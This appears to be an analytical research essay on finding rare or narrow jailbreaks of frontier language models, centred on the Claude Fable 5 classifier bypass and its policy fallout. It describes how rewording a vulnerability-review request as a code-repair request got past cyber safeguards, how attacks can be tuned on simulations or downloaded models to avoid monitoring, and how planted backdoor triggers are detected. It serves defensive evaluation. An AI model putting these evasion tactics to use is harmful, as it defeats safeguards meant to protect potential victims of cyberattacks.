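According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft's researchers found two signs of a planted trigger. The model tends to output the training examples that taught it the trigger, and its attention focuses on the trigger in an unusual way. A model that is naturally sensitive to phrasing has no such examples to output. Khilar's method also needs a version of the model from before someone planted the trigger, and a model with a natural weakness may have no clean version for comparison.

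Those differences suggest that natural phrasings are harder to find, but others suggest they are easier. Someone who plants a trigger usually picks a phrase that nobody would type by accident, and may train the model to ignore similar phrases. Natural weaknesses can cover a wide range of ordinary wording, as Karne's indirect requests did. A recovery rate for planted triggers therefore doesn't set an upper or lower limit on how many natural phrasings a search would find.

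The results are most informative when the search method doesn't rely on evidence left by planting the trigger. The text optimisation in the Trojan Detection Challenge comes closest to this, and it was no better than chance at finding the exact triggers. That should make testers cautious about assuming a search has found every working phrasing, even when it has found some.

### Does optimised search find failures that matter?

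One objection to optimised search is that it finds prompts nobody would type and misses some that people do. Suppose a search finds a meaningless string that always works, but misses a polite phrasing that also works and appears once in 100,000 queries. In 100 million ordinary queries, the polite phrasing will appear about 1,000 times and the string will probably never appear. If a developer blocks the string and reports the problem as fixed, those failures will still occur.

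Searches miss phrasings partly because they repeat whatever earns a good score. Once an attacker model finds one weakness, exploiting it again may be easier than looking for another. Panfilov and colleagues add that attackers trained against one model often do poorly against newer ones. If such an attacker fails, the new model may be safer, or it may have weaknesses the attacker didn't learn to exploit.

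How often a jailbreak string appears in past traffic is the wrong measure of its danger, because attackers also optimise their prompts and can copy a string once someone has found it. A fairer test is to compare the search that found the prompt with the search a real attacker could carry out.

By that standard, some optimised prompts matter less than they seem. UK AISI's search needed expert developers, accounts that the companies wouldn't ban, and hundreds of thousands of queries. UK AISI recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many queries, which would make such a search harder to complete.

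Attackers can sometimes avoid this by searching somewhere other than the target system. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red developed its attacks on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in the company's office, then used them on the real one. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item, ordering another expensive item to sell at a loss, and cancelling another customer's order. Monitoring the real machine would have missed the failed attempts in the simulation.

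Open-weight models make this even easier, because attackers can run them on their own computers, where no company can count the attempts. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warns that people can reuse one fixed attack text across many requests, and that the developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded. If a phrasing found on a downloaded model also works on a company's hosted product, the first query the company sees may be the one that succeeds.

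## What did the Claude Fable 5 case show about narrow jailbreaks?

The case showed that outsiders can find a bypass within days of a model's release even when thousands of hours of testing turned up no universal jailbreak. We can learn much less from it about rare phrasings because, from what is public, researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards with an ordinary-looking request that unlocked little.

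### From release to redeployment

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, which is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to selected organisations, which use that skill for defence. Fable 5 was for everyone, so Anthropic added classifiers to block requests that call on the skill. When the classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

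Anthropic's launch announcement reports that an outside bug bounty, which pays people for the flaws they report, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. It also reports that outside red teams found none on long tasks, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test, and that Fable 5 complied with none of another partner's single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, with or without 30 public jailbreak techniques. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says testing totalled thousands of hours, including work by the US government and Anthropic's own staff. By comparison, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours in April, according to the US think tank CNAS (2026).

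Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's researchers found the bypass that week and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials on a call about something else, and then with the Treasury secretary. The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and a second model. That afternoon, a formal directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

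Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day.

A hacker also claimed a jailbreak shortly after the launch, in the same week as Amazon's report. Anthropic rejected the claim, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) attributes the directive to a jailbreak by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, but Anthropic and the main news reports attribute it to Amazon's findings.

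### How serious was the bypass?

Officials treated the jailbreak as a threat to national security. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), sources said that Amazon had reached dangerous parts of Mythos. One source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said that a fix or a pause would have prevented the shutdown. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reported that the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the vulnerabilities, and the agency believed that someone could strip away Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called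 the issue serious but easy to resolve. He also accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product before safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its 30 June account, it acknowledged that Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. But Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

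Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and was apparently the only outside expert who had read it at the time. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concludes that the requests were normal defensive work and that the directive was misguided. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris acknowledges that colleagues who supported the letter hadn't read the paper. Kahn also points out that the model had to find the flaws to repair them, so an attacker could use the same process.

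The published evidence favors Anthropic's account of what Amazon obtained. Anthropic named models that could do the same, while the officials, in the statements above, don't identify any flaw or attack that only Fable 5 could have produced. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself. According to Moussouris, Amazon used code with known flaws and code with flaws the researchers had planted. Weaker models could find those flaws too, but this doesn't show what Fable 5 would have found if given the same request on code with a subtle, unknown flaw. The officials' fear would be justified if the request gave access to Mythos's full skill on such code. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it hasn't published a test on code with flaws of that kind.

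The directive is weak evidence of the jailbreak's severity, because the government had other concerns. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a worry that an organisation linked to China had used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

### In what sense was it narrow?

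Wording did affect whether Fable 5 complied. By Moussouris's account, it refused when the researchers asked it to review code for security problems, but complied when they asked it just to repair the code. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. The difference between the two requests resembles the one between direct and indirect requests in Karne's experiments.

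But programmers routinely ask for code to be repaired, so the wording must have appeared in Fable 5's traffic almost as soon as the model was released. Nobody would have noticed a failure, because a user who asks for working code and gets it has no reason to complain, and a judge looking for harmful answers would probably see a helpful one. More queries wouldn't have revealed the problem until someone decided that such an answer counted as a failure.

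Whether it should count is debatable. A repaired file shows where the flaws were, so it gives the user most of what Fable 5 refused to provide. But Anthropic's description of its cyber safeguards, published after the redeployment, lists fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as a benign use that the classifiers aren't meant to block. It classes finding flaws that other tools can find as "low-risk dual use", much of which Anthropic blocks anyway as part of its safety margin, and developing exploits as "high-risk dual use", which Anthropic intends to block. A request for repairs can lead from the first of these categories into the second without the user changing the prompt.

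The exploit demonstration is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the bypass as minor, because the classifiers are supposed to stop automatic exploit generation. The code may have had an innocent purpose, since a script that tests a repair sometimes has to trigger the original flaw. And if Haiku 4.5 could write the same code, the bypass gave attackers little practical help. But the classifiers would still have let through one kind of output they were built to block.

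Amazon's paper was still unpublished when Moussouris discussed the case on the podcast Security Conversations, and the public accounts omit most of the measurements, including how many wordings Amazon tried, what share worked, and how often the same request succeeded when repeated. They also don't establish whether the refusal came from the model's training or from a classifier. On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass was narrow in that it unlocked few behaviours, but there is no sign that it needed rare words.

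Reports also differ on how many companies found the workaround. Fox Business says that Amazon and five other companies found it. Axios says only that at least five other companies called officials, and Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. If six companies found it independently within three days, that would be strong evidence that a wide range of wordings worked.

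### What a search for universal jailbreaks can overlook

If a tester has 20 kinds of cyberattack task and calls a technique universal when it unlocks at least 15, the count of universal jailbreaks leaves out a technique that unlocks 14, as well as one that unlocks a single task completely. Testers looking for breadth also have little reason to follow up a partial success. FAR.AI's leaderboard, for example, dropped combinations that did poorly on the first few requests.

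Testers can also miss a bypass because of the requests they choose. The partner that recorded no compliance had asked for help with planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Testers wouldn't normally include a request to repair code, because it doesn't look harmful. The hours spent testing also can't be used to calculate a limit on *q*, because the rule of three requires a count of independent attempts.

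Other tests did find failures that weren't universal. Hall's company, 0DIN, runs a bug bounty and tries all the jailbreaks in its catalogue on each new model. Eleven worked on Fable 5 before Anthropic suspended access, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. 0DIN sells security testing and didn't specify in its post what the eleven unlocked, but the trend suggests that the models have improved and still have some weaknesses.

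*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran automated attacks using 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Across two families of attack, the success rate against Fable 5 was 2.72%, a low rate that would still mean about 213 successes if each request counted once. This result is compatible with finding no universal jailbreak, because hundreds of successes can each depend on a different technique.

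Concentrating on universal jailbreaks still makes sense because an attacker can use one for every stage of an attack, while an attacker with a narrow jailbreak may need a new one for each step.

### Rating a phrasing that is hard to find

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how to describe a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic responded with a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on the sum of four scores.

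- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have. If this is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.
- Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
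- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. Public techniques get the full score, and those that take months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential get zero. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a level in between for those that standard red-teaming can find.

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. For example, they might raise it if the developer has no quick fix or if combining the jailbreak with another makes it worse.

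The table compares the Amazon bypass, as each side described it, with a hypothetical phrasing that reliably unlocks expert-level help with many kinds of attack but took a specialist team months to find. The entries are inferred from the draft's criteria and are not official ratings.

| Axis | Hard-to-find phrasing, confidential | Same phrasing, posted online | Amazon bypass, Anthropic's account | Amazon bypass, officials' account |
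|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | High | Zero | High |
| Breadth | High | High | Not needed | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | High | High | Not needed | Unclear |
| Discoverability | Zero | Full score | Not needed | Probably high |

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass is CJS-0 however easy it was to find, but by the officials' account it could be near the top of the scale. The two sides disagree almost entirely about capability gain, which depends on what other models can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it before then would have been severe, but one that did so today would be CJS-0 because every scanner already detects the flaw.

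Mitchell reports that Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 jailbreak is a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. The same prompt would have scored lower the day before it was shared, even though the model was the same.

One argument for the lower score is that a developer with several reports should usually start with the technique that attackers already have. If only a trusted researcher knows a phrasing, the developer may be able to fix the flaw before anyone misuses it. Counting discoverability also gives researchers and companies a reason to keep dangerous findings private while they work on a fix.

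But the score depends on the phrasing staying secret. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that a confidential phrasing leaks or someone else finds it. Over the 18 days between the directive and the lifting of the controls, the chance is about 17%. The gist of Amazon's finding was in the press by 15 June, only six days after the release. The developer may also be wrong about who has the phrasing, since an attacker who found it independently would have good reason to keep quiet.

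Months of search and a promise of confidentiality also protect in different ways, although the draft gives both a zero. Difficult searches get easier as methods improve, and a single leak removes the protection that difficulty provides.

It would be better to report two ratings, one for the present and one for the day after a jailbreak is published. The present rating would help a developer decide what to fix first, and the other would show how much damage a leak could do. Software security already makes a similar distinction. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw is, while the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it soon. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks to both systems for lessons about scoring jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise a score that understates the risk,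 so they could already take publication into account, but nothing requires them to.

### What "blocked in over 99% of cases" covers

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. It says that in the rest, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement how many cases there were, how much their wording varied, or whether any of the wordings were new to the classifier. We therefore can't use the figure to estimate how often the classifier would block requests that don't use this technique. Even for requests that do, the failures could mean that every attempt has a small chance of getting through, or that up to one wording in 100 always gets through.

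Suppose the tested technique accounts for 80% of the ways to get the same help through an innocent-looking coding request, and the classifier blocks 99% of those. Overall, the classifier could block anywhere from 79% to 99% of the ways, depending on how many of the remaining 20% it blocks.

The classifier probably blocks more than exact copies of the Amazon request, because Karne's retrained classifier caught indirect requests well. But Kirch and colleagues' probes transferred poorly to attack methods missing from their training data. Close variants of the Amazon request are therefore probably harder to use than before, while a request that gets the same result with a different method may work as well as it did.

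Anthropic also says that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour couldn't meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The high block rate counts against the first prediction, at least for the reported technique, and the extra false alarms support the second. A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities, so in this case the new classifier mostly changed which model would handle the request.

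Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring about the system as a whole, but the old safeguards had still let the Amazon request through. To measure protection against variants, testers who hadn't seen the classifier's training examples would need to write new requests for the same help, along with equally varied harmless ones, and report how many of each the classifier blocked. They would have to repeat the test for each new model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found that 8.19% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, three times the rate for Fable 5.
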